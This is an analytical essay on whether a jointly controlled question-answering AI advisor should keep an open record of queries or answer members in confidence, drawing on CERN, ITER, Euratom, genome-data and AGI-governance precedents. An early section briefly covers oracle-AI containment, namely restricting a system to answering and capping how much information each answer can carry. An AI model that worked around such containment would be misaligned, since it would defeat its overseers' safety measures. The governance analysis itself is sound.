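# Should a jointly controlled AI advisor publish every answer or advise its members in confidence?

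## What is a jointly controlled AI advisor, and what would publishing its answers mean?

A joint advisor is an AI system that several states or organisations control and that only answers questions. Each of these members may question it, so they need to agree in advance on a rule about who else sees the exchange. Under an open record, all members see every question and answer, while under confidential consultation only the member that asked sees its question and the answer. An open record would let members watch one another for attempts to gain a secret advantage, but it would also give each of them any dangerous or commercially valuable knowledge the others had obtained. Confidential consultation keeps such knowledge with the member that asked and may encourage franker questions, but the other members can only guess what it asked and learned.

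No group of states or companies is known to run a joint advisor. There are a few proposals for owning a powerful AI system jointly, one as recent as January 2026. Evidence about whether to publish answers or keep them confidential therefore comes mostly from older institutions that had to decide what their members could see.

### A system that only answers questions

AI safety researchers call a system of this kind an oracle. In *Thinking inside the box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom define an oracle AI as one whose only action in the world is to answer questions, which excludes a system that also sends emails, runs code or trades shares. They studied this restriction as a safety measure and concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous. A persuasive wrong answer can lead people to act on it. Later designs try to limit this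 influence, for instance by capping how much information an answer can carry or by having the system choose its answer as if nobody would read it.

Such safeguards protect people from the oracle, but much less from its owners, who remain free to act on what they learn. Suppose that three states, A, B and C, jointly own an advisor. A asks for a vaccine design. B asks for the weak points of its own power grid. C is about to auction bonds and asks for the lowest price it should accept, called the reserve price. A then asks how a rival would respond to a blockade. The advisor only writes answers, but A can act on them with its laboratories and navy, B with its engineers and C with its treasury.

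*Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a report by William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, lists expected military benefits of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the most capable humans at essentially all economically relevant cognitive work. These benefits include intelligence gathering and analysis, strategic decision-making, cyber offence and defence, drone control, and military research. Of these, only drone control plainly needs a system that acts, and much of the rest could reach a government as text.

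How much power an answer gives a member depends on how much better it is than the best answer available elsewhere. If B could rent a commercial system (its outside option) that would find the same weak points in a week, the joint advisor saves B a week. If nothing else could find them, access to the advisor matters a great deal, and so does any rule that limits access.

For some questions, the advantage also depends on nobody else having the answer. A vaccine protects A's population just as well if B and C get it too, though A's drug companies might object. But if bidders learn C's reserve price, they have little reason to offer much more. And a rival that reads a forecast of how it will respond to a blockade can respond differently, so disclosure might make the forecast wrong as well as useless.

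### Who might own one together

Intelsat, the precedent in the Forethought report, set up the first global satellite communications system. The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states founded it in 1964 under interim agreements. Each member's share of the vote depended on its estimated use of the system. This gave the United States 60.1 per cent at the start, though important decisions needed a further 12.5 per cent from other members. Members provided capital and paid usage charges in exchange for satellite service, a return on their investment, and free access to all inventions, technical data and information.

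That last entitlement covered information about how the satellites worked. Forethought's list of benefits includes no right to hear the telephone calls they carried, and the armed forces set up separate systems for their classified traffic. The line between equipment and traffic is less clear for an AI advisor, because it writes the messages itself instead of carrying other people's. A treaty that copied the Intelsat wording would leave members arguing over whether advice about C's bonds counts as technical information. The report also raises the possibility of tiered membership, with full access to the technology for a few founders and less for later members, but it does not mention access to the answers.

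Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the precedent into a draft treaty. Its nine founders would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, and members would agree not to train frontier models outside the project without its approval. Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority of votes, and the United States would hold 52 per cent of the votes. Major decisions, including deploying a model, releasing its weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) and constraining the principles that govern its behaviour, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Countries outside the project but in good standing could buy restricted access through an API, which lets users send requests to a system running on someone else's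 computers.

The draft does not specify who would see a member's questions. Disclosure is not on its list of major decisions, so unless the founders wrote a rule into the treaty or treated disclosure as part of the decision to deploy, 52 per cent of the votes would be enough to set one. That voting rule favours the United States. The draft does aim to prevent the AI from being loyal to any single country, but an AI with no such loyalty could still advise two rival countries, each in confidence.

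Openness gets more attention in other proposals, which are modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory whose founding treaty requires it to publish its results. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, wants countries and companies to pool their efforts in one transparent, civilian project. His *My recent lecture at Berkeley* says the world should know that no participating organisation can secretly misuse the technology. He also wants staff to be able to disprove quickly any false claim from the leadership about who has access to what. Yet in the final stage of his plan, various parties get remote access to the most capable AI to solve their own problems, perhaps with a cap on how much they use it. If A spends part of its allowance on the blockade question, the others can rule out secret misuse only if they, or somebody they trust, can see something of what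 A asked. Brundage doesn't specify who would be able to see this.

*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) proposes a European institution in which secrecy would be the exception. Hiding information without a clear security reason would be a warning sign that could end a research programme. The duty to be open falls on the institution's researchers and managers, however, and the blueprint warns against too much transparency about small operational details. The institution would first release its models openly, then license the weights of riskier models to qualified firms, and finally, for models that raise extreme security concerns, keep the weights and answer customers' requests itself.

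The stage matters for disclosure, though Petropoulos and colleagues do not discuss this where they set out the plan. A member that has a copy of the model can run it at home, and no central operator learns what it asks. All the questions arrive in one place only at the third stage. So if a joint advisor is to have a complete query log (the stored list of who asked what and when, with or without the answers), the members probably have to keep it on shared premises and consult it remotely.

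Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, describes the same choice in a plan for a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading AI companies. Users in all participating countries could reach the trained model through a central API, or the partnership could transfer the weights to a licensed company or agency in each country, which would serve users there. Monitors would watch the licensed bodies to prevent them from copying the model or retraining it for dangerous purposes. Belfield does not say whether anyone would see the users' questions. Under the central API, an open record would be easy to build because one operator would handle all the questions and answers. Under licensing, B's questions about its grid would stay with a body in B's own territory, and an open record would depend on B handing them over.

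One argument in Belfield's plan depends on this unsettled point. He expects adversaries to fear a surprise attack less from a joint project than from a national one, because it would be hard to secretly persuade allies and companies to go along. That seems right for decisions the partners make together, but the argument is weaker for advice. A member that can consult the system alone and in confidence can plan a blockade in detail without persuading anyone, and it needs its partners' agreement only if it needs their ships to carry out the plan.

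The reasons for joint ownership can also be reasons for confidentiality. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, by Martinet, Abecassis and colleagues, addresses mid-sized economies that lack the computing power to compete alone. It puts the United States' share of global AI computing capacity at about 75 per cent, China's at 15 per cent and the European Union's at 5 per cent. It warns that states relying on American or Chinese systems risk data theft and may be denied their suppliers' best capabilities. A government worried about data theft would also want to know who can read its questions in a shared system, including whether the member that hosts the computers can.

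### What "publish everything" runs together

The phrase "publish everything" covers three decisions: what to disclose, to whom, and when. People who agree on one may disagree on the others.

Publication rules differ first in what they disclose, which could be the bare fact that a member consulted the advisor, the question, or the answer. For B's power grid, the answer is the sensitive part. The other members could learn that B had asked for a survey of its own grid without learning where to cut it. For A's blockade, the question is more sensitive, since it alone would alarm the rival and the answer might add little. A rule that disclosed questions and withheld answers would suit B and expose A. C's question reveals little, because any government that sells bonds has to think about price, so C would mind only if the rule disclosed the number in the answer.

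The possible audiences are an auditor who checks on the members' behalf, all the members, or the public. An open record does not require public release, so A, B and C could read each other's questions for years while outsiders saw nothing. How much this difference matters depends on the number of members. With three members, opening the record to all of them adds two readers besides the member who asked. Forethought's 2026 draft invites all other countries and the largest companies to join, and with dozens of members an open record would be hard to keep from the public for long.

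The rule should also specify whether members can see an entry at once, after a period fixed in advance (delayed release), or never. Revealing C's reserve price before the auction could cost C money, but revealing it after the sale would probably do little harm unless C wants to sell again on similar terms. B's weak points stay dangerous to reveal until B repairs them, which may take years, so a delay that suits C could be far too short for B.

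The table shows what each of the two basic designs requires. "Optional" means the members could add the disclosure and still be using the same design.

| Item | To an auditor | To all members | To everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fact of asking: which member, and when | Open record: at once. Confidential consultation: optional. | Open record: at once. Confidential consultation: optional. | Open record: optional. Confidential consultation: optional. |
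| The question | Open record: at once. Confidential consultation: never. | Open record: at once. Confidential consultation: never. | Open record: optional. Confidential consultation: never. |
| The answer | Open record: at once. Confidential consultation: never. | Open record: at once. Confidential consultation: never. | Open record: optional. Confidential consultation: never. |

The two designs can overlap in the top row. Confidential consultation protects the question and the answer, but it still allows a notice to all members that A used the advisor twice in March. Belfield describes something similar for data centres, where auditors would receive anonymised usage reports and one technical check would show whether a chip was in use for an unreported training run without revealing what it was computing. An open record could in principle omit names, so that members saw every question without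 learning who had asked it. With three members that would hide very little, because B and C each know which questions they did not ask.

Most of the mixed designs begin with the auditor's column. Under verified confidentiality, a trusted body or a technical proof confirms that a member kept the rules, without showing the content to the other members. If the trusted body has to read the questions to do this, the asker is no longer the only one who sees them, and the design is less private than strict confidential consultation. A technical proof might avoid that. Either way, confidentiality also requires that one member's questions not affect the advisor's answers to another. If A's question about a blockade influences the advisor's next answer to C, A's secret has leaked even though nobody opened the log.

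The usual two options leave out many mixed designs. If each item can be released to an auditor, the members and the public at once, later or never, and the auditor never learns anything later than the members do, nor the members later than the public, then each item has ten possible schedules and the three items together have a thousand. Most of these combinations have no merit, but some clearly do, such as releasing A's vaccine design to the world while keeping secret who asked for it.

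The members also don't have to use the same schedule for every question. A rule could send vaccine designs to everyone and grid surveys only to the member that asked. Someone would then have to sort the questions. If A labels its own, it has an obvious reason to label its question about the blockade as one about shipping statistics. An auditor would have to read A's questions to label them, which A may not accept. If the advisor sorted them, the members would have to trust its judgement about secrecy as well as its answers.

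## What does CERN have to publish, and what may it keep back?

The proposals modelled on CERN draw on its founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), which European states signed to build a joint laboratory at Geneva. A version amended in 1971 is still in force.

The paragraph of Article II that requires CERN to publish its results first limits what it may study. CERN exists for nuclear research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character" and research essentially related to it, and may have no concern with work for military requirements. The paragraph then requires CERN's experimental and theoretical results to be "published or otherwise made generally available". The next paragraph confines CERN to a list of activities, such as running particle accelerators, studying cosmic rays, and training and advising other researchers.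 Changing the definition of a programme takes the votes of two-thirds of all member states.

This wording sets no deadline, and it binds CERN but not the states that own it. Under Article III, those states should help exchange scientific and technical information, but each may withhold anything it has if it considers that disclosure would harm its security. This exemption was already in the original text, which the UK Foreign Office's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1960) reproduces. The military exclusion limits only what CERN works on, so an army can still read CERN's papers.

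### What counts as a result

CERN requires its authors to make original research publications freely available at once, under an open-access policy it adopted in 2014 and last updated in 2021. CERN's guide for authors, *Open Access to Publications*, adds that peer-reviewed articles must carry a licence that lets anyone reuse the work if they credit its creator. In a working review of 2023 and 2024, CERN staff put the share of articles published this way above 96 per cent.

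But "at once" means at publication, and a paper must pass internal review first. According to the same guide, experimental physicists need approval from the Director of Research and Computing or their department head before they submit to a journal, although some experiments build this approval into their own procedures. These rules don't require CERN to publish a draft that fails review.

The data behind the papers can take much longer to appear. The policy of CERN (2020) for the Large Hadron Collider, its biggest accelerator, distinguishes four levels:

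- Experiments release additional data supporting a published result along with the paper.
- They release simplified samples for teaching on a schedule that each experiment sets.
- Reconstructed data, in which physicists have already turned detector signals into usable measurements of particles, should start to appear within five years of the end of a data-taking run. An experiment may hold them longer while its own analyses continue, but it has to release the full set when the collaboration closes.
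- Raw data mostly stay inside, because outsiders could not make meaningful use of them. Even individual scientists in the collaborations have no general direct access.

In July 2024, ATLAS, one of the large experiments, released data from its 2015 and 2016 proton collisions, about nine years after recording the oldest of them. Duellmann's account of the policy links the embargo to how the collaborations are funded. Institutes that pay for a detector expect the first chance to make discoveries with it. Members of a joint advisor could make a similar claim about a question they had spent years formulating.

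CERN also keeps some of its deliberations private. Under the *Council rules of procedure* (2023), its governing Council, made up of delegates from the member states, meets in open, restricted or closed session, and only the open sessions are public. The archive page for *Council closed sessions* lists 265 records that only authorised readers can search. CERN's *Open Session Minutes* (2017) include an item reporting decisions from the restricted and closed sessions, so the public can learn of a decision without hearing the argument that led to it.

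CERN's *Policy on the Management of Intellectual Property in Knowledge Transfer Activities* (2020) sets separate rules for inventions. Staff should report a promising technology to CERN's knowledge-transfer experts and keep it from the public until those experts decide how to protect it. CERN tells the inventor within four weeks whether it will seek a patent. When spreading the technology conflicts with earning revenue, spreading it takes priority. Even so, CERN can give one company an exclusive licence if bringing a product to market requires heavy investment. It refuses to transfer technology for military applications.

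The same policy covers consultancy, meaning expert advice or specific studies for somebody outside CERN. This is the closest CERN comes to the work of a joint advisor, and it does this work under agreements that contain confidentiality provisions. CERN considers such requests only if no company in its member states has the expertise.

Consultancy is a sideline at CERN, and its policy is based on the assumption that this work will produce no new technology, so the comparison shouldn't be given too much weight. Still, CERN seems to use "result" to mean a finding from its own scientific programme, not every answer it gives a client. A joint advisor has no scientific programme and produces only answers to members' questions. If its founders borrowed the word "results" from CERN, they could argue over whether the duty to publish covered all of its output or almost none.

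### How three other treaties handle secrets

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, has owners who are more suspicious of one another than CERN's are: the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom), China, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. Article 10 of their agreement, which accompanies the European Commission's *Commission Decision of 17 November 2006 on Provisional Application* (2006), requires the organisation to publish scientific results or make them widely available, but only after a reasonable period that allows for "appropriate protection", chiefly patents. ITER's founders wrote this kind of delay into the treaty, while CERN leaves it to internal policy.

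Under an annex to the ITER Agreement, a member that makes an invention during the project must share the details with the other members. It must also license the invention to them free of charge for publicly funded fusion research, and on equal terms for commercial fusion. ITER may use a supplier's existing trade secrets to build and repair the reactor, but must keep them confidential. Article 20 of the Agreement restricts members to peaceful uses of what they receive, and no member has to transfer technology in breach of its own export-control laws.

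Article III of the *Convention for the establishment of a European Space Agency* (2005), first signed in 1975, requires ESA to publish scientific results after the scientists responsible for an experiment have used them. A member state can withhold information to protect its own security, but only if it obtained that information outside the agency. ESA must share the inventions and technical data it owns with all member states, which may use them for their own purposes without charge. The article doesn't require ESA to give them to the public, and transfers of ESA technology outside the members' territories need authorisation.

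That did not settle how to treat secrets that arise within the agency. ESA and its member states later agreed separately to protect classified information whose unauthorised disclosure could damage any party's interests, including information that originates in ESA.

The Euratom Treaty of 1957 dealt with such secrets from the start. Articles 24 to 27 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) cover findings from Euratom's research whose disclosure could harm the defence interests of one or more member states. The procedure has four steps:

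1. The European Commission gives the finding a provisional security grade.
2. It sends the finding to all member states at once, and they must protect it to the same standard.
3. Each state has three months to ask for the grade to be kept, changed or removed.
4. The highest grade that anyone requested then applies, and only a unanimous Council can change it.

One cautious state can therefore impose secrecy on all the others for as long as it likes. Article 25 extends the grades to patent applications that member states report to the Commission. Article 27 makes the state that asked for secrecy responsible for compensating an applicant for any resulting loss, which gives governments some reason not to ask lightly.

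CERN and Euratom date from the same decade, and both concern nuclear research among European states. Euratom deals with nuclear energy, which is much closer to weapons than CERN's particle physics, and its treaty, unlike CERN's, includes security grades. This contrast suggests that subject matter strongly influenced how much openness governments would accept, though four treaties are too few to establish a rule.

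### The vaccine and the power grid

Suppose the joint advisor had to follow each of these clauses. Member A asks it for a vaccine design, and member B asks it for the weak points of B's own power grid. In the table, both answers count as results of the organisation's own research, leaving aside for now whether the treaty would permit the questions.

| Clause | A's vaccine design | B's grid survey |
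|---|---|---|
| CERN, Article II | Public, with no fixed date. | Public, with no exception for security. |
| ITER Agreement, Article 10 | Public after time to obtain a patent. | Public after the same delay, if it counts as a scientific result. |
| ESA, Article III | Public after the responsible scientists have used it. | Open to all members as technical data. Public only if it counts as a scientific result. |
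| Euratom Treaty, Article 24 | No security grade unless disclosure could harm a member's defence. | Open to all members. B can keep it from the public once the Commission has graded it. |

The vaccine causes little trouble under any of the four. A might want a lead for its own drug companies, and ESA's wording could give it one if "the scientists responsible" meant A's scientists rather than the advisor's operators. Under ITER's rules, the organisation would own the design and license it to every member on equal terms, so A would gain no lead by asking first.

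None of the four clauses would keep B's survey from A and C. The security exemptions in the CERN and ESA conventions cover information that a member brings from outside, so B could refuse to hand over its wiring diagrams. But the weak points the advisor worked out from those diagrams would be the organisation's own finding, which the exemptions don't cover. This gap matters less at a physics laboratory, which has little reason to work out where a member state is vulnerable. For an advisor it could be the main problem, because B needs to supply the diagrams to get a useful answer, and the answer is more dangerous than the diagrams.

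Euratom's procedure gives B the most protection. The provisional grade immediately keeps the survey from the public while the members are still deciding, and B's vote alone can block declassification later. But B depends on the Commission to recognise the danger first, and the Commission then sends the survey to every other member, so even the highest grade protects B only against saboteurs outside the group, not against A. Confidential consultation would need a clause allowing the organisation to withhold its own findings from some of its owners, and none of these treaties has one.

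### Does CERN prove that an open record is workable?

CERN's member governments keep plenty of secrets elsewhere, but for more than seventy years they have shared a powerful scientific instrument under a treaty that requires publication. The argument from CERN is that the owners of an AI advisor could do the same.

I don't think CERN's record supports requiring a general advisor to publish every answer. CERN's members could promise openness because Article II had already excluded most of what they would want to hide. Their equipment also helps enforce that limit, since nobody can use a particle accelerator to find the lowest price member C should accept for its bonds. A general advisor could work on that question as readily as one about physics, and its members would probably ask it about everything.

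CERN's practice also differs from an open record in that it publishes finished work that has passed review, and in some cases releases the data years later. It doesn't publish a list of what each government wanted to know, and has had no need to compile one, because its member states fund common programmes instead of each submitting private questions.

CERN's scientists also lose less from publication than an advisor's members would. CERN's data policy warns outside users that they will lack the tacit knowledge the collaborations built over decades of designing and running the detectors, so insiders keep an advantage even after the data are public. But a joint advisor could explain A's answer to B and C as thoroughly as it had to A, so disclosure would remove most of A's lead.

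A defender of the open record can reply that the treaty could narrow the permitted questions. That would make the comparison with CERN much stronger, because the founders would be copying the limits in Article II along with the duty to publish. But they could not copy the limits word for word. Designing a vaccine is applied medicine, so a strict test of "pure scientific and fundamental" research would exclude A's question as well as B's. The founders would need their own list, perhaps basic science, public health and climate.

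CERN's members approve a few large programmes in advance, but an advisor's members could not do this for thousands of questions a day. They could vote on categories instead, but an official or the advisor itself would still have to decide whether each question belonged to a category on the list. B's survey would presumably fall outside the list, and B would then have to take it elsewhere. A narrow list would also exclude most of the military uses that make a very capable system attractive to governments.

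The limits would also have to survive political pressure. *Science for Peace and the need for Civil Clauses at universities* (Altmann, Amaldi and colleagues, 2025) describes how European governments and the European Commission have begun to question rules that reserve research for civilian purposes. In June 2024, the directorate of DESY, a German accelerator laboratory, opened a discussion on whether to allow military research. Altmann and colleagues are campaigning to keep such rules, so their account is partisan, but the events they describe show that a civilian mandate can be questioned decades after it was adopted.

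CERN's mandate is unusually hard to change because every member state must accept any amendment to the CERN convention in writing. An advisor's founders could protect its list of permitted questions in the same way. If an ordinary majority could change the list, a member that had agreed to an open record for vaccine research could later see that record extended to questions about its defences.

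## What happened when genome data were released daily and when they were sold?

Founders who agreed to share an advisor's answers about vaccines would still have to decide how soon to share them and on what terms, because CERN's treaty leaves both open. Around 2000, two organisations were sequencing the human genome (working out the order of the chemical units in human DNA). A publicly funded project put its sequences online within a day for anyone to use, while the company Celera sold access to its own. Because both produced the same kind of data, we can judge their rules by what other researchers later did with the genes.

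### The 24-hour rule

The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 and came to include laboratories in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, France, Japan and China. From 1992, its two American funding agencies required laboratories to put their maps and early sequences into public databases within six months. In February 1996, the project's leaders met in Bermuda and agreed on what became known as the Bermuda Principles, under which laboratories were to release new human sequences daily, within 24 hours of producing them.

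Maxson Jones, Ankeny and Cook-Deegan (2018), in *The Bermuda Triangle*, trace the idea of daily release to biologists who studied a nematode worm. In the 1970s and 1980s, these biologists began sharing unfinished results to check quality and coordinate their work, because journals were too slow for either purpose. Two of them, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, later took up human sequencing and argued for daily release there too. Scientists also feared that gene patents would hold up research, and it is generally harder to patent something that is already public.

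An open record would help an advisor's members coordinate and improve the quality of their work in much the same way. C could see that A had already asked for a vaccine design, and could check the answer for mistakes before building on it.

Some of the project's leading scientists and administrators worried that the rule would spread poor data through hasty release or conflict with government policies to promote patents. Germany, Japan and France had to make exceptions to data policies they already had or were preparing. Maxson Jones and colleagues attribute the outcome partly to money, since the US National Institutes of Health and the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, together paid for 90 per cent of the human sequencing, and countries that wanted to stay in the project had to accept their terms. The economist Heidi Williams writes in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation* (2010)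 that a laboratory that broke the rule could expect the breach to count against its next grant application.

A dominant member of a joint advisor could impose openness in a similar way, as the United States could under Forethought's draft treaty. But that member would have less power to enforce the rule, because governments would depend less on the advisor than laboratories do on their grants.

The project also applied the principles flexibly. It took until early 1998 to turn them into formal policy, and it kept revising them until 2003 to protect the laboratories that produced the data. These laboratories usually planned to publish their own analyses, so the revisions set out how others could use the data while treating the laboratories fairly. The laboratories gave up exclusive access but kept some claim to the credit. This arrangement works among scientists, whose careers depend on credit,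 but it would offer little to A's drug companies, which would want the market for the vaccine.

### What Celera sold

Celera formed in May 1998 and planned to sequence the whole genome within three years. It published an incomplete draft in February 2001, at the same time as the public project, and then stopped sequencing. The public project continued, and by 2003 it had sequenced every gene in Celera's draft. Until it reached a given gene, Celera could set the terms on which others used that gene's sequence. Williams describes these terms:

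- Anyone could look at the data on Celera's website or on a free DVD, after agreeing not to pass them on or use them commercially.
- Academic researchers could use the data in non-commercial work and publish what they found.
- Larger institutions could buy access. Drug companies reportedly paid between $5 million and $15 million a year, and universities and non-profit institutes between $7,500 and $15,000 per laboratory.
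- Anyone who wanted to use the data commercially had to negotiate a licence.

Companies paid these fees even though they knew the same sequences would be free within about two years. Craig Venter, who led Celera, explained, "They didn't want to wait for it."

The two rules also put the organisations in unequal positions. Celera could use the public project's sequences as freely as anyone else, without having to give anything in return. An open record limited to members avoids this, provided that they all ask the advisor their questions. A member that read the others' answers but asked its own questions elsewhere would have the same advantage as Celera.

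### How much later research Celera's terms prevented

Williams studied whether these restrictions held back later work on the genes. Her data cover 27,882 genes, of which 1,682 (about 6 per cent) had at first come only from Celera. For each gene, she counted the scientific papers published from 2001 to 2009 that linked it to a disease or another trait. She also recorded whether scientists had found such a link, by a looser and a stricter standard of certainty, and whether any laboratory offered a diagnostic test based on the gene by 2009. The table compares Celera's genes with 2,851 others sequenced in 2001.

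| Outcome by 2009 | Celera's genes | Other genes |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of papers since 2001 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| Link to a trait, looser standard | 40.1% | 56.3% |
| Link to a trait, stricter standard | 4.6% | 7.3% |
| Used in a diagnostic test | 3.0% | 5.4% |

These gaps probably overstate the effect of Celera's terms. The public project had targeted some genes of known medical value, such as the one linked to Huntington's disease, so the genes left for Celera were less promising on average. Scientists had also published less about them before 2001. When Williams adjusted for earlier publications and each gene's position on the genome, the gaps shrank. She puts the remaining loss at roughly 20 to 30 per cent, but the adjusted estimates vary more widely, from about 12 to 15 per cent for papers to 22 or 23 per cent for diagnostic tests and 28 to 35 per cent for links at the looser standard.

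Counts of earlier papers may not capture every reason why a gene was unpromising. Williams therefore followed individual genes from year to year, which removes the effect of constant differences between genes. Papers about a gene increased in the first year after it became free and stayed at the higher level. If researchers had only held back finished papers until the restrictions ended, the increase should have been brief.

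She also compared Celera's genes with one another. The public project sequenced 1,047 of them again in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and earlier publications on a gene didn't predict which year it was sequenced again. The two groups soon had similar numbers of new papers each year, but scientists continued to know less about the genes that had stayed under Celera's terms for the extra year. The results are consistent with scientists having lost a year of research to the extra year of restriction and never making it up. This comparison is cleaner but smaller, and the gap in known links was significant at the usual 5 per cent level only in 2007 and 2008.

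Academics could use Celera's data without paying, but Williams suggests that the terms still deterred them because many were unsure what they had agreed to. One scientist told her that she didn't know whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. Companies risked having their ideas copied, because to negotiate a licence they had to tell Celera what they planned to develop, and Celera was developing genetic products of its own.

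C's laboratories could face the same difficulty if A held a vaccine design and offered to license it. They would have to explain their improvement to A before they knew whether A would let them use the design.

Some of the measured loss may not be a loss to science as a whole. If researchers avoided Celera's genes and worked on others instead, total research might have fallen by much less than 20 to 30 per cent. Williams acknowledges this, and notes that the loss to science would then depend on how much worse the substitute projects were. She also cites a study by Murray and colleagues that found a similar effect with genetically engineered mice controlled by the chemical company DuPont. After the restrictions on the mice ended, citations to papers about them rose by 20 to 40 per cent compared with citations to papers about other mice.

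After Celera appeared, the public project moved its target date up from 2005 to 2003 and decided to release an early draft. Many observers credit the competition for this. If the prospect of selling data brought Celera into the race, exclusivity may have sped up the sequencing even though it slowed later work on Celera's genes. Williams's study therefore doesn't show that the world would have been better off without Celera.

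Williams suggests that a lump-sum reward might have been better than Celera's restrictions. A public body could have paid Celera for its data and made them free at once. An advisor's members could similarly pay A for the work behind a useful question and then share the answer. That seems most worthwhile where A had to contribute its own expensive laboratory results, since otherwise A spends little on asking.

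### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

A more recent release is closer to an open record, because an AI system produced the answers. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts, most of them written by an unreleased model. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), the manuscripts claim progress on 372 problems in fields such as geometry, algebra and computer science. OpenAI's announcement, *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, estimates that an average result took as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service.

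OpenAI also published versions of many proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. About 42 per cent of the main results had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). OpenAI called the manuscripts raw research data and warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors.

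The next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The blogger thezvi (2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that all three came from a group without Lean proofs. OpenAI also revised 14 others, some to repair proofs.

Accounts differ on who found the problems. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI said an internal audit found them, while Infobae credits outside experts. The withdrawals are therefore weak evidence that publication led outsiders to catch mistakes. They do show that one error can affect several answers from the same system. If an advisor gave A and C related answers in confidence, C might never learn that A had found a flaw affecting both.

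Outsiders have examined only a small part of the rest of the collection, and their findings are mixed. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts in number theory, his own field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he thought seven were relevant, and only one had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the collection to be correct or repairable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician reports that a senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away.

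When the same mathematician asked ChatGPT about the collection, it dismissed at least one high-profile result as a serious hallucination. ChatGPT may have found a real error or made one itself, and a human expert would have to find out which. An advisor's members would face this problem every day. They could use AI to read more of the record than their staff could, but they would still need people to settle disputed cases.

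Outsiders still have something to check after a proof passes a computer check. In September, OpenAI published a proof concerning the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and a version in Lean, a language that lets computers check proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the two did not match. Hansen believes the Lean code contains a valid solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs. Hansen's team could compare them only because OpenAI had published both.

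OpenAI handled another result more secretively. On 26 October it announced a proof that Yang-Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. It gave the 1,147-page manuscript to a committee of five physicists, who wanted to be convinced it was correct before releasing it. They released the Lean code first. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a hostile blog post, then argued that OpenAI had proved only a weak form of existence, which the official statement of the problem explicitly excludes. It also reports that within hours other groups began using AI to reconstruct a written proof from the code.

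A later post on the same blog, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, criticizes the month of secrecy for letting OpenAI's claims circulate while nobody outside could challenge them. The committee defended the delay as a responsible check. Both positions have some merit, but the committee's would have been stronger if OpenAI had also kept its claims private until the check was done.

Confidential consultation allows the same tactic. A could announce that the joint advisor had judged its vaccine safe, while withholding the full answer and any warnings in it. The members could forbid this by requiring anyone who cites an answer in public to release it in full.

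OpenAI's release also differs from an open record because the company chose what to include. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. OpenAI published statistics on the attempts, but Sutherland argues that it should also identify the problems the model failed to solve. An open record would automatically include these failures, so members could see where the advisor was unreliable.

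### How far this applies to the members' questions

Williams's percentages don't apply directly to A's vaccine design. Confidential consultation would hide more than Celera did. Scientists could look at Celera's sequences and decide whether they were worth pursuing, whereas C might not know that A's design existed, so the loss could be larger than in the genome case.

However, the public project took up to two years to re-sequence Celera's genes, whereas C could put A's question to the advisor in minutes. Confidentiality would therefore do little to hold back later research if C thought of the question and had the information needed to ask it. It would do the most harm when the question was unexpected or the answer relied on A's own laboratory data. In those cases, the genome evidence is a reason to be wary of even a short delay, since a year's head start for A could leave everyone else's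 research permanently a year behind.

The genome evidence is much less relevant to A's question about a blockade. Williams measured papers and diagnostic tests, which are useful to people other than their producers. If A's rival could read the blockade plan, it might well do further work on it, but A would count that as a loss. Likewise, publishing C's reserve price would help bidders without adding to anyone's research.

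Outside checking could still be valuable for these questions, because A might act on a bad forecast and start a conflict. But the rival is best placed to spot a mistake in A's forecast and may prefer not to point it out, whereas mathematicians who read OpenAI's proofs mostly want to know whether they are correct.

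## Would a shared record deter members from seeking secret advantage?

The main security argument for an open record is that members have less reason to use the advisor to get ahead in secret if they know the others will read everything. Publishing A's question about a blockade would add little to anyone's research, but it might stop A from asking. The physicist Niels Bohr made the same argument about the atomic bomb.

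### Bohr's open world

After escaping from occupied Denmark in 1943, Bohr learned in England that the Americans and British were building an atomic bomb. In his *Open Letter to the United Nations* (1950), he called for an "open world" and quoted three memoranda in which he had made the same case privately since 1944.

Bohr reasoned that no country could keep a lead in atomic weapons for long, because production would become simpler until any nation with large industries could manage it. Fear of being left behind had already driven several countries to explore the weapon in secret. In 1944 he told President Roosevelt that a temporary advantage "may be outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security". He believed that to prevent a secret race, states would have to share their scientific discoveries and open every major technical enterprise, including military ones, to international control.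 He thought inspectors could carry out this control because making the explosive material took distinctive industrial work.

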